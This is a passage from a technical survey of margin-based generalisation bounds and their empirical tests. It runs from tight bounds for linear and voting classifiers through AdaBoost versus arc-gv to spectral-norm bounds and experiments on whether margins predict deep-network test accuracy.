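Larsen and Schalburg closed the remaining gap for linear classifiers. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length 1 and every margin γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

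test error ≤ p + c [ √( p · ( ln(e/p)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ],

where c is a fixed constant whose value they do not give. With p = 0.1 in the running example, the main part of the square-root term is 0.057. The corresponding part is 0.096 in the bound of Grønlund and colleagues and 0.1 in the 2002 bound, before constants.

Since the theorem holds for all margins at once, one can choose γ after looking at the data. Suppose 9,999 of the 10,000 points have margins above 0.1 and one point has a margin of 0.001. Setting γ to the minimum margin gives a useless bound, because 1/(0.001² × 10,000) is 100. But with γ = 0.1, p is 0.0001, and the main terms add up to 0.059 before constants. They would add up to 0.056 if the last point also had a margin above 0.1.

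The proof builds on that of Grønlund and colleagues, which replaces the infinitely many possible weight vectors with a finite list. It multiplies the inputs and weights by a random matrix that maps d dimensions to k. This roughly preserves the score w·x, and the chance that the score changes by more than ε shrinks like e^(−ε²k/c). The proof then randomly rounds the projected weights to a grid with spacing of about 1/√k, which leaves about e^(ck) possible weight vectors.

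After this treatment, an example with margin above γ usually still has a margin above γ/2, and a misclassified example usually stays below γ/2. For this to hold on nearly every point, k must be a constant times (ln n)/γ². The error bound depends on the size of the list through its logarithm divided by n, which gives k/n, or (ln n)/(γ²n). In the running example, k is about 900, ignoring the constant, for any d.

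Grønlund and colleagues bounded the effect of rounding separately for fresh and training examples, then added the two bounds. Larsen and Schalburg observed that rounding affects both kinds of example in much the same way, so most of the effect cancels, and they bounded the difference instead. A Gaussian random matrix has the same distribution in every direction, so once the inputs are scaled to a common length, the chance that rounding moves an example's margin across γ/2 depends only on that margin. This chance can therefore replace the ramp loss in a second Rademacher argument. The tighter bound lets them use a smaller k, of order ln(e/p)/γ².

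### What "tight" means

The bound is tight up to constant factors, because Grønlund and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. For almost any γ, p and n, there is a distribution for which, with constant probability, some classifier has at most a fraction p of its training margins at or below γ but a test error about as high as the upper bound allows. Therefore, no better bound that uses only these quantities can hold for all distributions and all linear classifiers. The true error on a particular data set may still be much lower than the bound.

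The lower bound also doesn't show whether a sensible algorithm would choose the worst classifier. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved that the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of order 1/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n, with no logarithm of n. The extra logarithm is needed when a bound must hold for every classifier that achieves the margin.

| Result for p = 0 | Classifiers covered | Main term | Value at γ = 0.1, n = 10,000, before constants |
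|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor (1999) | all with margin at least γ | (ln n)²/(γ²n) | 0.85 |
| Grønlund and colleagues | all with margin at least γ | (ln n)/(γ²n) | 0.092 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | all with margin at least γ | ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.056 |
| Hanneke and Kontorovich | the maximum-margin classifier | 1/(γ²n) | 0.01 |

The bound in the last row leaves little room for improvement. Grønlund and colleagues showed that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution that permits margins of γ but on which, with probability at least 1/100, the algorithm's error is of order 1/(γ²n). The exception is low-dimensional data. In dimension d, the best possible rate is the smaller of d/n and 1/(γ²n), so at γ = 0.1 a low dimension improves the rate only if d is below about 100.

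Hanneke and Kontorovich proved the same guarantee for the Perceptron, an algorithm from 1958 that is not designed to maximise the margin. It starts with w = 0 and cycles through the examples. Whenever it misclassifies one, it adds that example's input times its label to w. It stops after a full pass without mistakes. The final classifier's margin can be tiny.

The average version of the result follows from the Perceptron's mistake bound. If the data are separable with margin γ by a boundary through the origin, the Perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes before it stops. If we draw n + 1 examples, run it on all of them, and then repeat the run without an example that never caused a mistake, we get the same classifier, which labels the missing example correctly. So at most 1/γ² of the examples can be misclassified when left out of training. Averaged over samples, the test error after training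 on n examples is therefore at most 1/(γ²(n + 1)). This bound has no hidden constant, and for γ = 0.1 and n = 9,999 it equals 0.01.

Test error can be low even when the classifier's own margin is small, as long as the data permit a large margin and the algorithm uses few of the examples to build the classifier. This is encouraging for gradient descent, because it approaches the maximum-margin solution slowly.

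### Gradient descent after finitely many steps

The 1/log T convergence rate alone guarantees that every training point has a positive margin only after a number of steps T exponential in 1/γ. For γ = 0.01, e^(1/γ) is more than 10^43.

Shamir (2021), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, showed that gradient descent generalises long before then. Suppose that some unit vector has margin at least γ on every example that the distribution can produce. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, started at zero with learning rate 1, then has a test error of order

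1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n)

after any number of steps T, up to logarithmic factors. Until T reaches about n, the error bound falls in proportion to 1/T, at the same rate as the bound on the training loss. After that the training loss can keep falling, but the bound on the test error stays at order 1/(γ²n) however long training continues. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01 at step 1,000. They are both 0.01 at step 10,000.

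The proof is simplest for gradient flow with the exponential loss. Let L be the average training loss and u the unit vector with margin γ. The slope of L along u is at least γL in size, so L falls at a rate of at least γ²L², which gives L ≤ 1/(γ²T) at time T.

The weight vector w also stays short. Suppose the loss has reached ε. The vector u multiplied by ln(1/ε)/γ has margins of at least ln(1/ε), so its loss is at most ε. Because the loss is convex, gradient flow moves w closer to any vector with a lower loss. Since w started at zero, its length is at most twice that of the scaled u, or 2 ln(1/ε)/γ.

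If the average loss is ε, then at most a fraction √ε of the training points have a loss of √ε or more. Every other point has a raw margin above (1/2) ln(1/ε), and dividing that margin by the largest possible length of w gives a normalised margin above γ/4. For example, an average loss of 0.0001 means that at least 99 per cent of the training points have such a margin. Applying a first-order margin bound then gives a bound on the test error.

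This argument never gives a margin above γ/2, so it cannot recover the convergence theorem of Soudry and colleagues. A margin smaller by a factor of four is still enough for the generalisation bound, because it increases the 1/γ² term only by a constant factor of 16.

In high dimensions almost any sample is separable, even with random labels, but Shamir makes the stronger assumption that all future examples also have a margin of γ. Even one mislabelled example in a million violates this assumption if the same input also occurs with the correct label. The title's "never overfit" therefore applies only to problems without label noise or overlapping classes.

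The guarantee also covers only the number of test errors, not the test loss. Schliserman and Koren (2023), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the expected test loss for almost any smooth loss function. For losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, the rate is (log T)²/(γ²T) + (log T)²/(γ²n), so the worst-case test loss eventually rises with T. This agrees with the rising validation loss that Soudry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

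For losses that shrink more slowly as the margin grows, the worst-case test loss rises much sooner. If the loss shrinks like 1/m² at margin m, the rate is (1/√T + √T/n)/γ. It is lowest at T = n, and by T = n² the worst-case test loss is no better than a constant. Stopping early can therefore affect the test loss even when the number of errors stays low. The constant in the upper bound is known only to be below 100,000, so the theorem describes how the loss scales but cannot predict its value for realistic sample sizes.

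Later work studied whether fewer steps are enough. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) adds a small penalty on the length of w and uses a learning rate that grows with n. It reaches the level 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms, in about (n/γ)^(2/3) ln n steps instead of about n. Ignoring constants, at γ = 0.1 this saves steps only for samples larger than roughly 200,000. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that a large, adaptive learning rate makes the training loss arbitrarily small within 1/γ² steps. It also proves that no gradient-based method is guaranteed to find a separating classifier in fewer than order 1/γ² steps. These results concern training, and a classifier that separates the sample may still have a poor margin.

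### Voting classifiers

Researchers have debated the margin account longest for voting classifiers. A voting classifier combines simple base classifiers h, which each output +1 or −1, into the score Σ aₕh(x), where the weights aₕ are non-negative and sum to 1. This is a linear classifier whose inputs are the base classifiers' outputs, but the size of the weights is measured by their sum instead of their Euclidean length. The margin on an example is the total weight of the correct votes minus the total weight of the wrong ones. If base classifiers with weights 0.5 and 0.3 are right and one with weight 0.2 is wrong, the margin is 0.6.

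AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s, builds a voting classifier in rounds. In each round, it trains a base classifier on a reweighted training set and adds that classifier to the vote. Each training example's weight is proportional to e^(−m), where m is the example's raw margin so far. Gradient descent on the exponential loss weights examples in the same way.

In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a data set of letters. After five trees, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4 per cent. After 1,000 trees, with more than two million nodes in total, the test error had fallen to 3.1 per cent. An earlier bound on test error grew with the number of trees and so predicted overfitting. But the smallest margins had increased. After five trees, 7.7 per cent of the training examples had margins below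 0.5, and after 100 trees none did.

For a finite set H of base classifiers, they proved that with high probability every voting classifier satisfies

test error ≤ p + c √( (ln n · ln|H|)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

Here |H| is the number of base classifiers available, and the bound does not depend on how many are used. The proof draws about (ln n)/γ² base classifiers at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and shows that their plain average usually agrees with the full vote. Grønlund and colleagues later adapted this scheme to linear classifiers. Schapire and colleagues called their own bounds too loose for quantitative predictions and presented them as explaining the shape of the error curves.

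### Larger margins and worse test error

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, proved a sharper bound for when every training point has a margin of at least γ. Its main term is (ln n · ln|H|)/(γ²n), without the square root in the 1998 bound. With 1,000 base classifiers, γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this is 0.025 before constants, compared with 0.16 for the 1998 bound. The only training margin the sharper bound depends on is the smallest, which suggests making that margin as large as possible.

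Breiman designed the algorithm arc-gv to maximise the minimum margin. It differs from AdaBoost only in how much weight it gives each new base classifier. If the classifier is right on 60 per cent of the reweighted examples, AdaBoost gives it a weight of 0.20 before normalisation. If the current minimum margin is 0.1, arc-gv subtracts 0.10 from that weight. Arc-gv's minimum margin converges to the largest possible value, provided the base classifiers are good enough. In Breiman's experiments, arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

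In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the comparison on five data sets, using 500 rounds of boosting and decision trees with 16 leaves. Each pair below lists AdaBoost first and arc-gv second.

| Data set | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
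| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

The results confirmed Breiman's finding, but arc-gv's trees were deeper, although all the trees had 16 leaves. Allowing greater depth makes many more trees possible, so ln|H| is larger and the bound is weaker at the same margin. Reyzin and Schapire also measured the gap between training and test error for individual trees, and it was larger for arc-gv on all five data sets. They concluded that arc-gv obtained its margins by using more complex trees, which is consistent with the 1998 bound.

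Tree depth explains some of these results better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the average depths differ by less than 1 per cent and the gaps per tree are 1.9 and 2.0 points, yet arc-gv made almost twice as many errors. The largest difference in error is on the ionosphere data, where each test set has only 36 examples, so the difference is about one and a half examples per trial.

To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on all five, and its test error was lower on four. They pointed out that the 1998 bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, so it does not favour arc-gv here. But the evidence that the distribution of margins explains test error is also weak.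 On the digits 4 and 9, AdaBoost's average margin was four times arc-gv's (0.20 against 0.05), yet their test errors were almost the same, at 6.28 and 6.38 per cent.

Reyzin and Schapire left open whether arc-gv could achieve a better overall margin distribution with base classifiers of fixed complexity, and whether its test error would then be lower. Later experiments with other methods improved the margin distribution at fixed complexity, but test error did not improve.

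The theory has also moved away from the minimum margin. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) proved a sharper bound than Breiman's, using a different point in the margin distribution and the training error at that point. They concluded that the minimum margin may not be crucial. In *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved a tight bound for voting classifiers. It has the same form as their bound for linear classifiers, with ln|H|/γ² replacing 1/γ² in the main terms. It again allows any γ, but counts the training points whose margins fall below γ.

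A small gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for infinite sets of base classifiers. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) narrows this gap and shows that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers achieves the best possible expected error.

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the minimum margin over the training points as large as possible. A few unusual points can determine this solution, and raising their margins may lower the margins of many others. The theorems guarantee a low test error when the minimum margin is large, but they do not imply that the classifier with the larger minimum margin will have the lower test error. For voting classifiers, *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) recommends looking for quantities other than margins that might better explain test error,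 since bounds based on margins alone can hardly be improved.

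## Do margins predict the test accuracy of deep networks?

Among networks trained in similar ways, those with larger normalised margins usually have higher test accuracy, but the relationship is unreliable. Researchers have trained networks that have large normalised margins but do no better than guessing, and changing the optimiser can change some margin-based measures by orders of magnitude while barely affecting test accuracy.

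"Predict" can mean three things here, and a measure can succeed in one sense and fail in the others. First, a theorem may use the margin to set a valid upper limit on test error, even if the limit is too high to be useful. Second, margins may correlate with test error across a collection of networks, which is enough for prediction but does not explain the error. Third, a larger margin may cause lower test error, which only an experiment that changes the margin while holding other things fixed can show.

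### The spectrally normalised bound

Raw margins are meaningless for deep networks, as they are for linear classifiers, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing a prediction. To correct for this, the linear bounds divide the margin by the length of the weight vector w. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) derived a corresponding divisor for deep networks in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*.

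Take a network with L layers of ReLU units and weight matrices A₁, …, A_L, and let h be the largest dimension of any layer, including the input. As before, p is the share of the n training examples with margin γ or less. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

test error ≤ p + ‖X‖R/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. If every input has length 1, then ‖X‖ = √n and the main term is R/(γ√n). The factor R is the network's spectral complexity:

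R = (‖A₁‖σ × … × ‖A_L‖σ) × [ Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖σ)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The spectral norm ‖A‖σ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network, meaning an upper bound on how fast its output can change as its input moves.

The second factor corrects for how many units carry substantial weights. The (2,1)-norm ‖A‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of A, each of which holds one unit's incoming weights. If only one unit has non-zero weights, it equals the spectral norm, but if many do, it can be much larger. The reference matrices Mᵢ can be any matrices chosen before seeing the data. Zero is the simple choice, but the identity makes more sense for a network with skip connections. The bound then depends on how far training has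 moved each layer from the identity.

For one layer with a single output and M = 0, R is ‖w‖, and the main term becomes ‖w‖/(γ√n), as in the linear bound. For deeper networks, the product of spectral norms can be a serious overestimate. Suppose the first layer triples one coordinate and divides the other by three, and the second layer does the reverse. The network then returns any input with positive coordinates unchanged, but the product of its spectral norms is 9.

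The product of spectral norms appears in the bound because the proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. A small error in one layer can grow by at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms, so that product determines how fine the list must be. The logarithm of the number of networks that can be built from these lists then bounds the Rademacher complexity.

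### A proof by random noise

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proves a similar bound more simply. PAC-Bayes theorems bound the average error of a random classifier drawn from a distribution that may depend on the training data. The bound increases with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from one fixed in advance.

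Neyshabur and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every weight of the trained network. If the noise is small enough, then with probability at least 1/2 it changes every output by less than γ/4 on all permitted inputs. Such a change cannot overturn a prediction with a margin of γ, so a bound on the noisy network's average error also gives a bound for the original network.

How much noise is safe depends on the spectral norms. If Uᵢ is the noise added to layer i, no larger than a fraction 1/L of Aᵢ in spectral norm, and the inputs have length at most B, the output changes by at most

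eB × (‖A₁‖σ × … × ‖A_L‖σ) × Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖σ/‖Aᵢ‖σ.

A larger margin therefore permits more noise. If the distribution fixed in advance is Gaussian noise of the same variance s², centred on zero, the KL divergence is the squared length of all the weights divided by 2s², so it shrinks as the noise grows. On this argument, a network with a large margin generalises because its weights need not be very precise.

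The final bound on test error, again up to constants, is p plus the square root of

B²L²h ln(Lh) × (‖A₁‖σ² × … × ‖A_L‖σ²) × Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ‖F²/‖Aᵢ‖σ²) / (γ²n),

together with a small term for the confidence level. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the published bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with its (2,1)-norm, is strictly better than theirs. An earlier version had used the sum of the absolute weights, which is worse when most weights are far from zero.

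### How large the bounds are

An idealised example shows how far these bounds are from useful. A network has three layers, each 500 units wide, and is trained on 60,000 examples. Each weight matrix preserves length in ten directions and maps the rest to zero, so its spectral norm is 1 and its squared Frobenius norm is 10. Every margin equals B, about the largest value such a network allows.

Without constants and logarithms, the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is √(9 × 500 × 30/60,000), or 1.5. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues gives the same value if the rows of each matrix have equal lengths. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so both bounds are vacuous. With the constants in Neyshabur and colleagues' proof, their bound is above 500. The classical bound based on the number of weights gives about 6 before constants, so the margin bounds improve on parameter counting here. But if each spectral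 norm were 3 and the margins stayed the same, the margin bounds would be 27 times larger.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, describe these earlier norm-based bounds as largely vacuous. Their own bounds rely on the observation that the weight matrices of trained deep networks often have approximately low rank, meaning they act on few independent directions. A matrix of width h and rank r can be specified with about hr numbers instead of h². In the example, where r = 10, the theory then requires on the order of L²hr = 45,000 training examples instead of L²h² = 2.25 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

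For matrices that are only approximately low-rank, Ledent and colleagues split each one into a part with a few large singular values and a remainder with small ones. They count parameters for the first part and use norms for the second. A tunable exponent sets the balance in each layer, and the bound holds for all exponents at once, so one can choose the best ones after training. A further version replaces part of the product of spectral norms with the sizes of the network's activations on the training data, which are usually much smaller.

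In experiments on MNIST, they varied the width of the hidden layers from 300 to 700. Their bounds grew more slowly with width than competing bounds, while the gap between training and test performance stayed about the same. But they left logarithmic factors out of all the plotted bounds, so the values can be used to compare the theories but not to guarantee any network's accuracy. They also encouraged low rank by using strong weight decay and extra linear layers.

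Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, improve the noise argument instead. A network may tolerate large weight changes in some directions and hardly any in others, so they replace equal noise on every weight with noise chosen to suit a matrix that describes these sensitivities. If only K directions per layer matter, where K is the number of classes, K replaces the factor h ln(Lh) in Neyshabur and colleagues' bound. With ten classes in the example above, this would shrink the bound about nineteenfold, ignoring constants. For a fully connected network without such structure, their bound is looser than Neyshabur and colleagues' because it has h² in place of h ln(Lh). The product of spectral norms remains in both cases.

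### What trained networks showed at first

Even when a bound is vacuous, the ratio R/γ in it can be a useful measure if it rises and falls with the test error. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet, an early convolutional network for images, on CIFAR-10 with either its real labels or random ones. They trained without any regularisation, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

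The raw margins looked similar with true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins with random labels were clearly smaller. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. Bartlett and colleagues also found that weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, did not visibly increase the normalised margins, which fits its small effect on test error.

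Comparisons between data sets were less clear. MNIST, where test errors of about 1 per cent are easy to reach, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. But the margins for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes, were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues considered this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. It also suggests that normalised margins do not reliably distinguish a data set that is hard to learn from one with random labels.

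Ranking networks trained on the same data is a harder test of margins than telling apart networks trained on real and random labels, where the task itself changes. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) ranked 100 convolutional networks trained on the same 10,000 images, with different initial weight scales to produce different test errors. Networks with lower test error had larger normalised margins across the training set, and the area under the curve of sorted margins predicted their relative performance. Only the initial scale varied, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the margins from other effects of that scale.

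### Margins at the input and inside the network

The bounds use the margin at the output, in units of score. Two proposed fixes are to measure it as a distance, either in input space alone or in the hidden layers as well. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tested both in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*.

The exact distance to a deep network's decision boundary is intractable to compute, but a linear approximation can estimate it at any layer. The estimate is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, divided by the length of that lead's gradient with respect to the layer's activations. If the correct class leads by 2 and the lead shrinks by 10 per unit of distance, the estimated distance is 0.2. At layer zero, which is the input, this approximates the input-space margin.

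Distances measured at a hidden layer also depend on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant c and dividing the next layer's by c changes no output, but it multiplies the distances measured between those layers by c. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the square root of the total variance of the layer's activations over the training set.

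They summarised the distances at each layer with five statistics: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower limit that exclude outliers. With the input and three hidden layers, this gave 20 numbers per network. They used a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. They fitted the regression to 90 per cent of a pool of trained networks and computed R² on the rest, repeating this for ten splits. R² is the share of the variation in the gap that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and can be negative for networks outside the fitting set.

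On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the predictions correlated very strongly with the true gaps and did much better than theoretical bounds. Margins at a single layer were not enough, and the whole distribution of margins predicted better than the smallest margin. This agrees with the boosting experiments, where the smallest margin was a poor guide. Jiang and colleagues concede that the comparison with the bounds is somewhat unfair, because a bound is meant to hold always, not to be close on average.

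Three of Jiang and colleagues' convolutional networks show why input-space margins alone can mislead. All had close to 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their test accuracies were 55.2, 70.6 and 85.1 per cent. The worst had trained on data with 20 per cent of the labels corrupted. The networks with higher test accuracy had larger hidden-layer margins but slightly smaller input-space margins. But Jiang and colleagues also cite 2016 work by Sokolic and co-authors, who found that training a network to increase an approximate input-space margin improved its generalisation.

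The regression predicts test accuracy but does not bound it. Its coefficients are fitted to networks whose test accuracy is already known, and the held-out networks come from the same pool. Its accuracy on them may not hold for a new kind of network or training method, and does not establish whether larger hidden-layer margins cause better generalisation.

Jiang and co-authors (2019) and Dziugaite and co-authors (2020) followed with larger comparisons of generalisation measures. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, conclude from these that no single measure explains generalisation under every change to training. They add that such comparisons often checked only whether a new setting moved the measure and the test error in the same direction. Jiang and co-authors tried to identify causes by varying training settings systematically. But a setting such as the learning rate affects many properties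 of a network at once, so this tests the effect of the margin only indirectly.

### Setting the margin by hand

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, controlled the margin directly. They rescaled all inputs to the same length and trained the network with a squared loss that is zero only when every training example has a chosen margin α. After every step, they reset each layer's Frobenius norm to a fixed value. If training reaches zero loss, every example has exactly the chosen normalised margin, with Frobenius norms as the divisor. The method controls the spectral norms less tightly, since fixing a layer's Frobenius norm only restricts its spectral norm to a limited range.

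They first reproduced the AlexNet result on a small scale, with fully connected networks and subsets of 1,000 MNIST images. One network learned the true labels with a target margin of 1, and another learned random labels with a target margin of 10. The weights were free to grow. After spectral normalisation, the true-label network had the larger margins, and its test accuracy was 81 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the random-label network.

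They then fixed the weight norms and raised the random-label target to 100, which reversed the order. The random-label network now had larger spectrally normalised margins than the true-label network, but its test accuracy was 10 per cent, chance level for ten digits, while the true-label network still reached 81 per cent.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, but it shows how little the theorem can guarantee here. The random-label network has an error rate of 90 per cent, so any valid bound on its error must be at least that high. The true-label network has smaller normalised margins and the same number of examples, so its bound is at least as high, although its actual error is only 19 per cent.

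Farhang and colleagues next trained two "twin" networks to fit the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images with the same target margin. One twin also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images with that margin. On the 500 shared images, the twins had very similar distributions of Frobenius-normalised margins, but test accuracy was 35 per cent for the twin trained on the extra images and 81 per cent for the other. A bound calculated only from those margins would therefore be nearly the same for both networks.

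Training on 1,000 wrong labels is arguably unrealistic. Farhang and colleagues made a similar comparison using only correct labels, though with just five MNIST images. They drew random weights until a network classified all five images correctly, then trained another network by gradient descent to give the same outputs on those images. They repeated this 1,000 times for each network width. At some widths, the sampled and trained networks differed significantly in average test accuracy, even though their margins and weight norms were almost identical. They suggest that the implicit biases of the two methods may account for the difference. If so, gradient descent has a bias that affects generalisation and that the normalised margin does not capture.

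### When the margin does control accuracy

The same recipe also produced some of the best evidence that margins predict test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and varied the normalised margin. In one experiment they changed the scale of the initial weights and kept the target margin at 1. In another they changed the target margin, kept the initial scale fixed and let the weights grow. In the last they used the full recipe to set the normalised margin directly.

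Larger normalised margins gave higher test accuracy every time. When Farhang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the curves from the different experiments nearly coincided. So the initial scale, which can change a network's accuracy from good to chance level, may affect accuracy largely by changing the normalised margin. This would also explain the result with 100 convolutional networks.

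They used a mathematical model of very wide networks to explain how the margin can matter so much here and so little for the twins. If the weights are random, the scores of an infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the scores on any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Among the random networks that fit the training labels with margin γ, the scores on a new input have mean γC₁ and standard deviation σ^L √C₂, where σ is the scale of the random weights in each layer, and C₁ and C₂ depend only on the data and the architecture.

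The prediction is reliable when the mean is large compared with the standard deviation, and that ratio is proportional to γ/σ^L, a normalised margin. When this margin is small, random variation between networks often flips the sign of the score. Once it is large enough that nearly every network gives the sign of C₁, increasing it further doesn't improve accuracy, because the remaining errors are on inputs where C₁ itself has the wrong sign.

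Under the model, averaging the scores of m networks divides the standard deviation by √m, so averaging 100 networks should help as much as raising the normalised margin tenfold. Farhang and colleagues tested this with ordinary finite networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones. The average of many small-margin networks reached the accuracy of a single large-margin network, and the curves closely resembled those of the Gaussian process.

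The model describes typical networks that fit the data with a given margin, whereas the margin bounds have to hold for every network. The model does not exclude unusual networks with the same margin and poor accuracy, such as those produced by forcing a network to fit random labels. These experiments used small fully connected networks, few images and a squared loss, so they are weak evidence about how much the margin matters in large modern networks.

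### Changing the optimiser

Some margin measures can fail to track test error even under ordinary training. Zhang and Louis changed only the optimiser or the learning rate, within ranges used in practice. Their main example is the path norm, which many researchers consider the strongest norm-based measure for ReLU networks. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. Multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c leaves the path norm unchanged. Zhang and Louis also divided the path norm by the training margin, which they took at the tenth percentile of the examples so that a few outliers could not determine it.

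ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, was trained on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. With SGD plus momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew, as did the path norm divided by the margin. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and went both down and up. With Adam at 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error differed little between the three set-ups.

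The trend during a single run can also reverse with the choice of optimiser. Once the network fitted every training label, the path norm divided by the margin drifted down under SGD and up under Adam, both at a learning rate of 0.01. In another test, on 10,000 images with some labels corrupted, the path norm rose with the amount of corruption when Adam used one learning rate and fell when the rate was changed tenfold. A conclusion about whether harder data produce larger path norms could therefore depend on the learning rate tested.

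Zhang and Louis then measured the instability of many other quantities. They trained networks with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds, for three architectures on both CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. For each architecture and data set, they compared pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, and recorded the typical factor by which each quantity differed within a pair.

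| Measure | Typical factor | Most stable combination | Least stable combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Sum of spectral norms over margin | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Path norm over margin | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | about 10^28 | 36 | about 10^82 |

The product of spectral norms does so badly because small differences multiply across layers. Tripling the norm of each of 50 layers multiplies the product by about 10^24. This product is the central factor in the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues.

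For many modern networks, the size of the weights is the wrong divisor for the margin. Normalisation layers rescale the activations, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant has no effect on the output or the margin. Dividing the margin by the size of those weights therefore makes it depend on an arbitrary scale. Zhang and Louis proved that in fully scale-invariant networks, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay to match can give the same predictions at every step with ever larger weights. When they did this on MNIST, the path norm grew by many orders of magnitude, with or without division by the margin, while the test error stayed near 10 per cent.

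The inverse margin, which uses no weight norm, was far more stable, but its behaviour still depended on the optimiser and its learning rate. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's inverse margin fell smoothly with more data when Adam's learning rate was 0.001. At 0.01, it stopped falling for a while as data was added, with no matching change in accuracy. In a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, it had a bump at around 1,000 examples under Adam but not under SGD.

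Part of this stability may come from the stopping rules. One of them ended training when the average loss fell below 0.01. A loss of 0.01 on an example corresponds to a margin of about 4.6 in any network, so networks stopped by this rule would tend to have similar raw margins even if they generalised very differently. Zhang and Louis warn that stability is not enough. The number of parameters is perfectly stable in their test but is still a poor guide to the accuracy of modern networks.

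They also consider the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers can select different solutions. They accept this where the predictions change, but they criticise measures that vary widely when the test error and predictions stay essentially the same.

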